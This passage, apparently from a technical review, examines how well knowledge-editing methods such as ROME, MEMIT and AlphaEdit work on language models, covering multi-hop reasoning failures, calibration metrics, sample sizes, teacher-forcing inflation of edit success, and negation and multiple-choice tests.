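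Among edited models, this danger is greatest when edits often fail but confidence stays high. After MEND edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, Hasegawa and colleagues found 33% accuracy on rephrased prompts, with an average confidence of about 52%. That confidence is well below 0.9, so sampling could still pick the right token in many cases. A successful edit can also cause a false reasoning step, since ROME sometimes makes a model answer a question with the edit target when the question merely involves the edited fact.

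### What edited models do in practice

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark to test whether edited models can use new facts, not only repeat them. Each item is a chain of two to four facts, at least one of them edited. In one item, the edits change the creator of the film *WALL-E* to James Watt and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered in, and the edits change the correct answer from Emeryville to Beijing. Zhong and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted an item as correct if the model answered any of them correctly.

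The table gives their results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The unedited model had to give the old answers.

| Model | Edit success | Multi-step questions, answered directly | Multi-step questions, with written steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Writing out the steps helped all three methods, but even ROME reached only half the accuracy of the unedited model. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that answering directly is hard because the model has to connect the facts internally. If it retrieves the first fact too late, the remaining layers lack the information they need to retrieve the second. Making redundant edits with ROME instead of a single edit raised accuracy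 on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it. Writing out the steps should avoid some of this problem, because the intermediate answer becomes part of the text.

Newer models and methods still do badly. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked edited models to think step by step on a version of MQuAKE. On two-step questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct edited with AlphaEdit got 41.9% of the individual steps right but only 14.0% of the final answers.

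They also counted how often a model stated the edit target and then contradicted itself, which they call self-refutation. The rate was 29.4% for the same model and method. This figure combines plain questions with a deliberately difficult test in which the model saw both the old and the new answer and had to describe the subject before choosing. On plain questions alone, rates ranged from 4.1% to 29.3% across the editing methods they tried on this model.

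Li and colleagues also tested unedited models by putting the new fact at the start of the reply and letting the model continue. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct then contradicted the fact 95.6% of the time. Adding an invented explanation of how the fact had changed, such as an agreement to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, reduced this to 6.6%. Li and colleagues take the 95.6% as evidence that inserting isolated facts is inherently flawed. But an unedited model would be expected to contradict a false statement, and AlphaEdit's rate on the same model was far lower, at 30.8% for the two-step items. A more cautious reading is that a model can produce the right token and then contradict it, so sampling errors can't be the only way to lose an edited fact.

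The paper's method, CODE, trains the model to reason as if it had seen such an explanation. With CODE, Llama 3.1 answered 67.0% of the two-step questions correctly, and self-refutation fell to 6.5%. Without the explanations in training, accuracy dropped to 14.8% and self-refutation rose to 22.7%.

Reasoning models show the same reversals. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using 100 zsRE facts one at a time. They let it write up to 1,024 tokens, compared with 50 for an ordinary Llama model of the same size, and had another model judge the answers.

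| Method | Edit success, ordinary model | Edit success, reasoning model |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 43% |
| ROME | 80% | 36% |
| MEND | 18% | 36% |

Reasoning doesn't always make an edit less effective, as MEND is an exception. Some reasoning chains may have hit the length limit before reaching an answer, but this probably wasn't the main problem, because a system that looked up the new fact and put it in the prompt succeeded 85% of the time on the reasoning model.

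One edit made Dagobert, a Frankish king, the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model's reasoning began with "Dagobert?", continued with "Wait, no", and ended with Clovis I, who is neither the edit target nor Oedipus, the father in the myth. Another edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model's reasoning treated Hornax as the name of the star, and its answer was "Hercules".

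Such reversals complicate the case against confidence filtering. Fu and colleagues found that confidence drops sharply around repeated words such as "wait" and "however", so a filter might raise accuracy by discarding chains in which an edited model abandons the new fact partway through. But it might equally favour chains that state the old fact from the start. Nobody has tested either possibility on an edited model.

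The usual tests of edit success can miss these failures completely. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Vision-R1, a reasoning model that answers questions about images. Scores were close to 100% in the conventional test, which feeds the model the edit target one token at a time and checks whether it predicts the next. They then let the model write freely, and counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and the reasoning relied on the new fact. The success rate was 5.5 to 99 percentage points lower than in the conventional test, depending on the method and the type of image.

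Part of the drop came from a formatting failure unrelated to whether the model had adopted the new fact. Fine-tuning and two other methods left Vision-R1 unable to produce its normal reasoning format. IKE, which only changes the prompt, kept the format in 85.5% of outputs. With a new photograph of the same subject, IKE succeeded 57.2% of the time if the image was compatible with the edit, but only 10.8% if the image contradicted it. When the image contradicted the edit, the model typically described the image, noted the conflict with the new fact and answered according to the image.

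Text-only models seem more likely to accept a fact from the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 followed false information supplied with a question 78% of the time, sometimes stating in its reasoning that the information conflicted with its stored knowledge. DeepSeek-V3, which does not write long chains of reasoning by default, had the same rate. An edit to the weights adds no such statement to the prompt, which may be one reason the edited model's reasoning returns to the old answer.

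These experiments scored the written answers, and in some cases the written reasoning, but none measured the model's confidence at the step where the edited fact appears. *CaseEdit* (2025) compares a model's probabilities before and after editing, but on multiple-choice questions with five options and no written steps. It is therefore unknown how many edited facts a model loses because it had too little confidence in them when it first wrote them, and how many it states with high confidence but rejects later in its reasoning. Researchers could separate the two cases by recording the edit target's probability at its first mention and repeating each question with the model always choosing the most probable token.

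## Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

To measure reliability, a tester collects a model's answers to a set of questions, gives each answer a confidence score and marks it right or wrong. The tester then groups answers with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this calculation needs only a confidence score and a correctness label for each answer, which most benchmarks already provide. Yet they found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so anyone who edits a model will usually have to measure the original model too.

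### From answers to a score

Suppose there are $N$ answers in $B$ groups. Group $b$ contains $n_b$ answers, with average confidence $\text{conf}(b)$ and accuracy $\text{acc}(b)$. The most common score is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the size of the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \rvert$$

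The groups usually cover equal ranges of confidence. Hasegawa and colleagues use ten, so one group holds all the answers with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. The adaptive calibration error (ACE) instead sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into $R$ groups with equal numbers of answers:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lvert \text{acc}(r) - \text{conf}(r) \rvert$$

Neither score distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. The miscalibration score (MCS) does, because it keeps the sign of each gap:

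$$\text{MCS} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\bigr)$$

For example, suppose a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence.

| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20, and ACE with two groups is also 0.20. MCS is 0 because the underconfidence in one half cancels the overconfidence in the other, so a tester who looked only at MCS would think this model was reliable.

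ECE can also miss the problem if the groups are too wide. If all 100 answers are in one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is 0. This is a particular risk after a successful edit, when most answers may have confidence above 0.9 and fall into a single equal-width group. ACE would spread them over several groups. In the experiments of Hasegawa and colleagues, the choice between ECE and ACE made little difference. For ROME on Llama 3 8B, with rephrased prompts from the WikiData-counterfact dataset, ECE was 0.143 and ACE was 0.144.

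### The limits of the signed score

MCS doesn't depend on the grouping at all. A group's average confidence multiplied by its size is the sum of the confidences in it, and the same holds for accuracy. If $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\text{MCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

This is average confidence minus accuracy. Since average confidence must lie between 0 and 1, a model with accuracy $A$ must satisfy

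$$-A \le \text{MCS} \le 1 - A$$

The MCS therefore cannot be positive (overconfident) for a model that is always right, or negative (underconfident) for one that is always wrong. Hasegawa and colleagues report both cases. Before editing, Qwen 2.5 7B got none of the WikiData-counterfact questions right and had an MCS of +0.066 on the original prompts. Llama 3 8B with IKE got all of them right and had an MCS of −0.011.

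Editing changes these limits because it changes accuracy. On the same prompts, ROME raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 27.7% to 98.6%, which lowered its highest possible MCS from 0.723 to 0.014. At that accuracy, the model could be well calibrated or underconfident, but barely overconfident.

The limits also help to catch misprints. For ROME on Qwen 2.5 7B with zsRE's original prompts, Hasegawa and colleagues list an accuracy of 98.3% and an MCS of +0.055, but the maximum MCS at that accuracy is +0.017. A minus sign is most likely missing, since an MCS of −0.055 would fit the ECE of 0.057.

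Using ECE and MCS together separates the error due to overconfidence from the error due to underconfidence. The overconfident groups contribute (ECE + MCS)/2 to the total error, and the underconfident groups contribute (ECE − MCS)/2. With IKE on Mistral 7B and rephrased WikiData-counterfact prompts, ECE was 0.291 and MCS was −0.191, so underconfidence accounted for 0.241 of the error and overconfidence for 0.050.

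ECE can be perfect even if every answer has the same confidence score, but the Brier score exposes that weakness. It is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), Xia, Ulmer and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions, with ten answers each and an overall accuracy of about 50%. A constant confidence of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 but a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0 for a measure that assigned 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. Researchers can also report a ranking score, such as AURC or AUROC, beside ECE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

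### Which number to use as confidence

All these formulas take the confidence scores as given, but there are several ways to produce the scores, and the same answers can look overconfident with one method and underconfident with another.

Hasegawa and colleagues use the product of token probabilities, which suits a short answer such as "Syria" but shrinks as answers get longer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) used datasets whose average answer length ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens. If every token had probability 0.99, a 286-token answer would have a probability of about 0.06, and a 2,403-token answer almost zero. One method in that study multiplied together the confidence scores of an answer's tokens, and its results fell towards zero whether the answers were right or wrong.

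A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for an answer of $T$ tokens is their product raised to the power $1/T$. Four tokens at 0.9 each then give 0.9 instead of 0.66. The result no longer depends directly on length, but it isn't the probability of the answer, so there is less reason to expect it to match accuracy. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik compared adding log probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, with averaging them. Averaging gave lower calibration error but made the models choose the right answer less often. It also kept confidence low, and OPT-1.3B never exceeded 0.5 when they averaged over whole sentences. Low confidence was appropriate for that model because it was usually wrong, but it would make an accurate model look underconfident.

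Even for short answers, the product can understate a model's confidence because the model divides its probability between different ways of saying the same thing. If an edited model gives "Syria" a probability of 0.6 and "the Syrian Arab Republic" 0.3, it is 90% confident of the country, but a test that scores only "Syria" records 60%. Adding the probabilities of all accepted names would fix this. A tester who can't list the names in advance can instead draw many answers, group those with the same meaning, and use each group's share as the model's confidence in that meaning. For short answers drawn at the model's unmodified probabilities, that share estimates the same sum.

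Researchers must also choose whether to rescale the probabilities of a fixed list of candidate answers so that they add up to one. If the edit target has probability 0.40 and the old answer 0.35, rescaling over just those two raises the target's confidence to 0.53. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed ECE with and without such rescaling for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average. For Mistral 7B on one film-review classification test, ECE was 0.891 without rescaling and 0.066 with it. Correcting for an inconsistency in how their software identified the model's answer reduced the average difference to 0.114.

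A tester can ask the same question in several wordings and combine the results, which gives low confidence to an answer that appears with only one wording. For an edited model, however, this mixes results from the original prompt with results from rephrased ones, which the tester most needs to keep separate. Agreement across wordings is therefore more useful for deciding how far to trust an answer in use than for finding where an edit fails.

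The last option is to ask the model how confident it is. This works without access to token probabilities and for answers of any length, but the model has to reply with a usable number. With one wording of the task, Mistral 7B gave one in only 0.2% of the film-review cases that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested.

### What the 2026 comparisons found

Several studies in 2026 compared these measures on the same questions, all with unedited models. The table shows ECE for token probability and for the model's stated confidence.

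| Study and test | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Karmakar and Chatterjee, Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU-Pro | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee, Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee, Gemma 3 4B on MMLU-Pro | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Xia and colleagues, average of 11 models on SciQ | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Xia and colleagues, average of 11 models on PopQA | 0.39 | 0.61 |

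Token probability was better calibrated than stated confidence in every row of Karmakar and Chatterjee's main comparison, but the size of its advantage varied a lot. That comparison used MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. The models answered only 16% to 29% of it correctly, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On four easier benchmarks, the difference in ECE between the two measures was usually close to zero or in favour of stated confidence. Someone editing a model can't assume that either pattern will hold for the edited facts.

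Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the comparison also depends on the text that precedes the answer. They tested five models on four sets of questions, 20 settings in all. Each model first gave an answer and a stated confidence. Kim and Kang then kept the answer fixed and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities in different contexts. This probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20.

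| | Token probability, after the bare question | Token probability, after the original prompt | Stated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Average ECE was almost the same in both contexts, although the models went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. AUROC also changed, so the new context altered the ranking of the answers as well as the level of the scores. In eight of the 20 settings, changing the context reversed which measure had the lower ECE. Most of the effect came from the instructions, such as a request to give only a short guess. The effect was weaker and less consistent in versions of the models without instruction training.

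Some of the difference in confidence between IKE and the methods that change weights could come from IKE's longer prompt. Hasegawa and colleagues also added "The answer is" to the end of zsRE questions, so the wording differs between their two datasets. To predict how an edited model will behave in a particular system, testers should measure its confidence with that system's prompt.

Agreement across wordings worked well in the study by Kissling and colleagues, who tested models on 7,731 facts, each worded five ways. The models chose from a fixed list of candidate answers whose probabilities added up to one. The table shows ACE for three of the larger models.

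| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One wording: probability of the top answer | 0.193 | 0.086 | 0.114 |
| One wording: lead over the second answer | 0.117 | 0.040 | 0.047 |
| Five wordings: average probability | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Five wordings: one minus entropy | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.371 |

The average counts a wording as zero if it led to a different answer. The entropy measure scores how evenly the five responses are spread over different answers, so it gives a confidence of 1 whenever all five agree, however unsure the model was each time. Counting how many wordings agreed also did worse than averaging, with Brier scores for these models of 0.110 to 0.153, compared with 0.076 to 0.095 for the average. So agreement helped most when Kissling and colleagues combined it with the probabilities.

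The comparison is imperfect, though, because the measures sometimes scored different answers to the same question. When the wordings led to different answers, Kissling and colleagues kept the one with the lowest confidence. They also warn that error levels from fixed lists of candidates are unlikely to carry over to practical settings, where a model can write anything. The lead over the second answer takes less computation because it needs only one wording, and it came close to the average for two of the three models.

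For long answers, the best evidence supports estimating confidence by sampling repeated answers to the same prompt. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. Their confidence score was the share of ten responses to a prompt that reached the same conclusion. Of the four methods they tested, only this one was well calibrated across models and datasets. Stated confidence did not correlate with accuracy in instruction-tuned models, and when the models judged whether their own answers were true, many gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1.

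Generating ten answers takes ten times as much compute as generating one. Comparing the answers also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, which a faulty edit could easily cause. Voting among reasoning chains has the same limitation.

A measure can also have a low ECE while barely separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Of the ten measures that Xia and colleagues compared, one based on the model's attention patterns had the lowest ECE on SciQ, at 0.02, and tied for the lowest on PopQA, at 0.05. But its AUROC was only 0.55 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA. Token probability had a much worse ECE on PopQA, at 0.39, but an AUROC of 0.84. Token probability was clearly the better measure for choosing which answers to trust, and a miscalibrated scale is easier to correct than a poor ranking.

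For an edited fact with a short answer, the best default measure of confidence is probably the total probability of all accepted names for the answer, given the prompt that people will use. Sampling repeated answers is better when the model reasons first or writes at length. A tester has to use the same measure before and after the edit.

### How many answers a comparison needs

The required sample depends on the size of the change that a tester wants to detect. For MCS, the calculation is simple. Take each question's confidence minus its correctness after the edit, and subtract the same difference from before the edit. The average of these results is the change in MCS. If $s$ is their standard deviation, a test with a 95% interval has about an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size $\delta$ when the number of questions is

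$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The results of Hasegawa and colleagues allow a rough estimate of $s$. They used 837 test questions from WikiData-counterfact and 1,301 from zsRE. For Llama 3 8B on rephrased WikiData-counterfact prompts, their standard deviations for MCS were 0.012 before editing and 0.011 after ROME. If the errors before and after editing were unrelated, $s$ would be about 0.47.

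| Change in MCS to detect | Questions needed |
|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | about 170 |
| 0.05 | about 690 |
| 0.02 | about 4,300 |

In that example, MCS went from −0.123 to −0.143, a change of −0.020. Under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so 837 questions were too few to show that ROME had made this model more underconfident. Hasegawa and colleagues give a standard deviation for each score but not an interval for the change between two scores, which is necessary to support a claim about the effect of editing.

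A paired bootstrap provides such an interval without assuming that the errors are unrelated. A program draws a sample of questions from the test set, with repeats allowed, and calculates the score on that sample before and after editing. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the changes in score. Kim and Kang used this method to compare confidence measures, with 10,000 repetitions and between 734 and 1,155 questions per setting. If a test has several wordings of each fact, the program should draw each fact with all its wordings, because the wordings of one fact aren't independent.

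ECE needs more care than MCS because chance errors don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with 0.80 confidence, 16 should be right, but it might easily get 14 or 18. Either result counts as a gap of 0.10, and the average gap from chance alone is about 0.07. With 84 answers, roughly a tenth of the WikiData-counterfact test, the average gap is about 0.035. An ECE of 0.04 on a test of that size may therefore reflect little miscalibration.

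*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a simulated image classifier. The classifier was perfectly calibrated, but samples of 200 answers in 15 equal-width groups consistently gave it a substantial calibration error. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so if an edit damages a well-calibrated model, the bias will tend to inflate the score from before the edit more than the score after it, making the damage look smaller. Groups with equal numbers of answers reduced the bias, which is a reason to prefer ACE to ECE in small tests.

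*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the error from grouping shrinks only with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. The best number of groups grows at the same rate, so it would double. A bootstrap interval doesn't remove the bias from grouping. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides a formal interval for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. This interval includes zero when the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration.

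The exact number of groups may matter less when comparing two measures on the same answers. Kim and Kang tried between 5 and 50 equal-width groups, and each time, changing the context reversed which measure was better in eight settings.

A control model can show how much a score changes for reasons other than the edits. In tests on 174 questions, Anand found that AURC rose by 0.107 in an edited model but by only 0.005 in a matched control. Anand's other comparisons used between 66 and 196 questions, which can be enough to detect an effect that large but would be too few to detect a change of 0.02. These intervals come from resampling only the questions, so they don't cover differences between editing runs. Hasegawa and colleagues ran each combination once, so a tester following their design would need to measure that variation by repeating the edits, for example with other random seeds or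 another set of facts.

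## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

An error in measured accuracy distorts the gap between confidence and accuracy as much as an equal error in measured confidence. Suppose an edited model's average confidence is 80% and a lenient test puts its accuracy at 95%. The model looks underconfident by 15 percentage points. But if users asking the same questions get right answers only half the time, it is overconfident by 30 points. A tester who trusted the test result might lower the confidence threshold for sending answers, which would let more wrong ones through.

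### The edit or the world

Most editing tests count an answer as correct if it matches the edit target, and many edit targets are false on purpose. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the targets in zsRE and CounterFact as counterfactual, whereas those in a newer dataset, WikiBigEdit, are real facts from Wikipedia. Whether the targets are true also depends on how a study uses the dataset. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses zsRE's true answers as edit targets and its false ones as misleading evidence.

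When the edit targets are false, a model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence match the edit 80% of the time. Developers can then use low confidence to find edits that failed, but users can't use the model's confidence to judge whether an answer is true. A model that gives "Syria" as DiCaprio's country with 95% confidence may be well calibrated to the edit while being badly overconfident when judged by the facts.

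The two standards mostly agree when the edit targets are true, but a few false targets can change whether the model appears underconfident or overconfident. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 edits from a source that is wrong about 50 of them, and the model then gives every edit target with 97% confidence. The model is 100% accurate and underconfident by 3 points when scored against the edits, but 95% accurate and overconfident by 2 points when scored against the facts. The developer can't tell from the model's probabilities which 50 edits are wrong, and so has to check the source.

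### Teacher forcing

In normal use, a model continues from whatever it has already written. Many editing tests instead use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens, so no prediction depends on the model's earlier predictions. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the software joins the question to the correct answer and gets a prediction for every answer token in a single pass.

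Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, illustrate the effect with the question "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?" The edit target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", which they treat as five tokens. The model first predicts "Beyoncé", which is wrong, but the software supplies "BC" and the model then correctly predicts "Jean". It gets the third token wrong and the last two right, so it scores 60%. When the same model writes the answer without being given any of the target tokens, it produces "Beyoncé is the writer" and scores zero.

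Part of the inflation comes from giving credit for single tokens. If a test required every token to match, teacher forcing would make no difference up to the end of the target, provided the software always takes the most probable token, because a model whose top choice is correct at every position would have written the whole target unaided. The rest of the inflation comes from stopping the check at the end of the target, which leaves out anything the model would have added.

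However, teacher forcing is the right way to compute the probability of a given answer. If the five token probabilities in the song example were 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, the full answer would have a probability of about 4%. A tester who compared that 4% with the 60% score would wrongly conclude that the model was underconfident by 56 points, when it had only given a low probability to an answer it wouldn't have written.

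### Edit success under realistic conditions

To measure how much the usual tests overstate edit success, Yang, Sun and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, with the true answers as edit targets. They edited Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with up to six methods, one fact at a time, using only questions that the unedited model had got wrong. They scored each edit with two tests. The usual test gave the model only the question, supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step (teacher forcing), limited the output to the target's length and gave credit for each matching token. The realistic test put instructions before the question, let the model write until it stopped on its own, and had GPT-4o-mini mark the answer right or wrong.

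On Llama 2, average edit success was 96.8% in the usual test and 38.5% in the realistic one. GRACE and WISE, two methods that store edits in components added to the model, lowered the realistic average by scoring 1.2% and 21.6%, but the other four methods still averaged only 52%. Across all the models and methods, realistic scores averaged 43.8% on zsRE, 55.7% on CounterFact and 38.9% on QAEdit, compared with about 96% on each in the usual test. Because scores fell sharply on all three datasets, the new questions in QAEdit were not the main cause of the drop. True edits did no better than false ones, although QAEdit's questions may be harder.

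Yang and colleagues also changed the parts of the test separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. The table shows their results, with each row adding one change to the row above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 100.0% | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini marks the whole answer | 100.0% | 95.4% | 88.6% |
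| Model writes to a natural stopping point | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| Instructions come before the question | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

They call teacher forcing the most severe problem because it reveals both the content and the length of the answer. In these results, the length matters far more, because edited models often begin with the right answer and then add something wrong or repetitive. The content matters more when the prompt includes instructions. With those prompts, switching from teacher forcing to free writing while keeping the length fixed lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1% and FT-M's from 93.7% to 80.0%.

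For calibration, confidence and accuracy have to refer to the same piece of text. If a model gives "Syria" a probability of 0.95 and then stops with probability 0.60, the answer "Syria" with nothing after it has a probability of 0.57. Comparing the 0.95 with the accuracy of everything the model goes on to write would exaggerate its overconfidence. It would be fair to use the accuracy of the first few tokens instead, but we would learn little about the reply that a user reads.

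This casts some doubt on Hasegawa and colleagues' finding that successful edits mostly leave models underconfident. In their test of ROME on Llama 3 8B, average confidence on the original prompts was about 94%, slightly below accuracy. If accuracy over the full reply were closer to the 56% in the table, the same confidence would be about 38 points too high. The two studies used different facts, and Yang, Sun and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so the finding needs rechecking but hasn't been overturned.

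Scores were lower still when edits accumulated. After 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits, edit success in the realistic test averaged about 9% across the three models, compared with about 42% in the usual test. FT-M scored 40.5% in the realistic test, while the other methods averaged about 3%.

The scoring method can also change which editor looks best. Pohl and colleagues found that MEMIT beat the other editors on CounterFact under that dataset's standard test but came last under the two other scoring methods they tried.

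### Negated questions and true-or-false questions

A model that produces the edit target in open-ended generation may still have learned little more than a link between a name and a word. The survey *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the main aim of editing as changing the underlying knowledge rather than just its expression. By that standard, the new fact should also affect the model's answers to questions whose correct answer isn't the edit target.

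Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with nine editors that locate and change specific weights, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For each of four datasets, they made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the prompt ends in "is not". In a second test, the model had to judge whether the statement that her mother tongue is English was true or false.

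The table shows the results for AlphaEdit on Llama. Higher figures are better in the first and third columns and worse in the second.

| Dataset | Edit target after "is" | Edit target after "is not" | Judges the new fact true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 65.8% |

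The other eight editors gave similar results on this model when the prompt ended in "is not". Liu and colleagues also reversed the edit, so that the model learned what Darrieux's mother tongue is *not*. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the model then gave the excluded answer to the ordinary question 83.0% of the time. On Qwen, AlphaEdit scored 31.2% on the true-or-false test for CounterFact, compared with 86.0% on the direct question.

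Liu and colleagues conclude that editing probably relies on shortcuts. They compare it to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. An editing method searches for the smallest change that produces "English", without any examples of when "English" would be wrong, so it is unlikely to take account of the words between the name and the answer.

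The results on three of the datasets fit this explanation well, but the claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama produced the edit target after "is not" in less than 9% of cases with each of the nine editors, and AlphaEdit did as well on true-or-false questions as on direct ones. The reversed edits still failed on this dataset, with the excluded answer appearing in 34% to 56% of cases.

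The negation test also lacks a baseline, because Liu and colleagues don't report how often the unedited Llama completes "is not" with "French". Language models have trouble with negation even without editing. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models wrongly flag negated statements as hallucinations, and that using AlphaEdit to add negated facts helped only slightly. Some of the failures after "is not" may therefore come from the original model.

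The true-or-false scores are probably too low, because Liu and colleagues left out statements the model judged true both before and after the edit but kept those it judged true before and false after. For example, if a model accepts 20 of 100 new statements before the edit and still accepts 15 of those 20 afterward, the score leaves out the 15 successes but counts the five failures.

### Choosing between the old and the new answer

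Gu and colleagues gave edited models a choice between the edit target and the unedited model's answer. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer but doesn't pick it when given the choice. Their main tests used 1,000 zsRE questions, Llama 3 8B Instruct and three editors: AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit.

| Model | With teacher forcing | Free writing, exact match | Free writing, marked by a model | Picks the edit target |
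|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit look like clear cases of surface compliance, since they raised the free-writing score far more than how often the model picked the edit target. Gu and colleagues write that models edited with these two methods picked the target less often than the unedited model, but the rates in their last column are slightly higher than the unedited model's. They also give conflicting accounts of which questions some of the multiple-choice tests used, so the columns may not be fully comparable.

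AlphaEdit is an exception to Gu and colleagues' conclusion that edited models with high scores have usually failed to learn the edit. The model edited with AlphaEdit did about as well at picking the answer as at writing it, and they accept that the method changed the model's memory. But the change was fragile. When the prompt included passages supporting the old answer, the model picked the edit target only 5.9% of the time. AlphaEdit also did more damage to the model's general abilities as edits accumulated.

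After editing a model with RLEdit, Gu and colleagues compared the log probabilities of the new and old answers and found an average difference of 8.17 in favour of the new one. If these are natural logarithms, the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one when the model wrote freely. Yet on multiple-choice questions, the model picked the new answer less than half the time. The model's confidence on direct questions would therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

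The two middle columns show that the marking method also affects the score. A language model judge gave AlphaEdit a higher score than exact matching did, and RLEdit a much lower one. A judge accepts synonyms that exact matching rejects, but Gu and colleagues argue that it becomes biased when it has to compare a target of under five tokens with a reply of up to 512. If a judge wrongly rejected one in ten correct answers, a calibrated model with 95% accuracy would appear overconfident by 9.5 percentage points.

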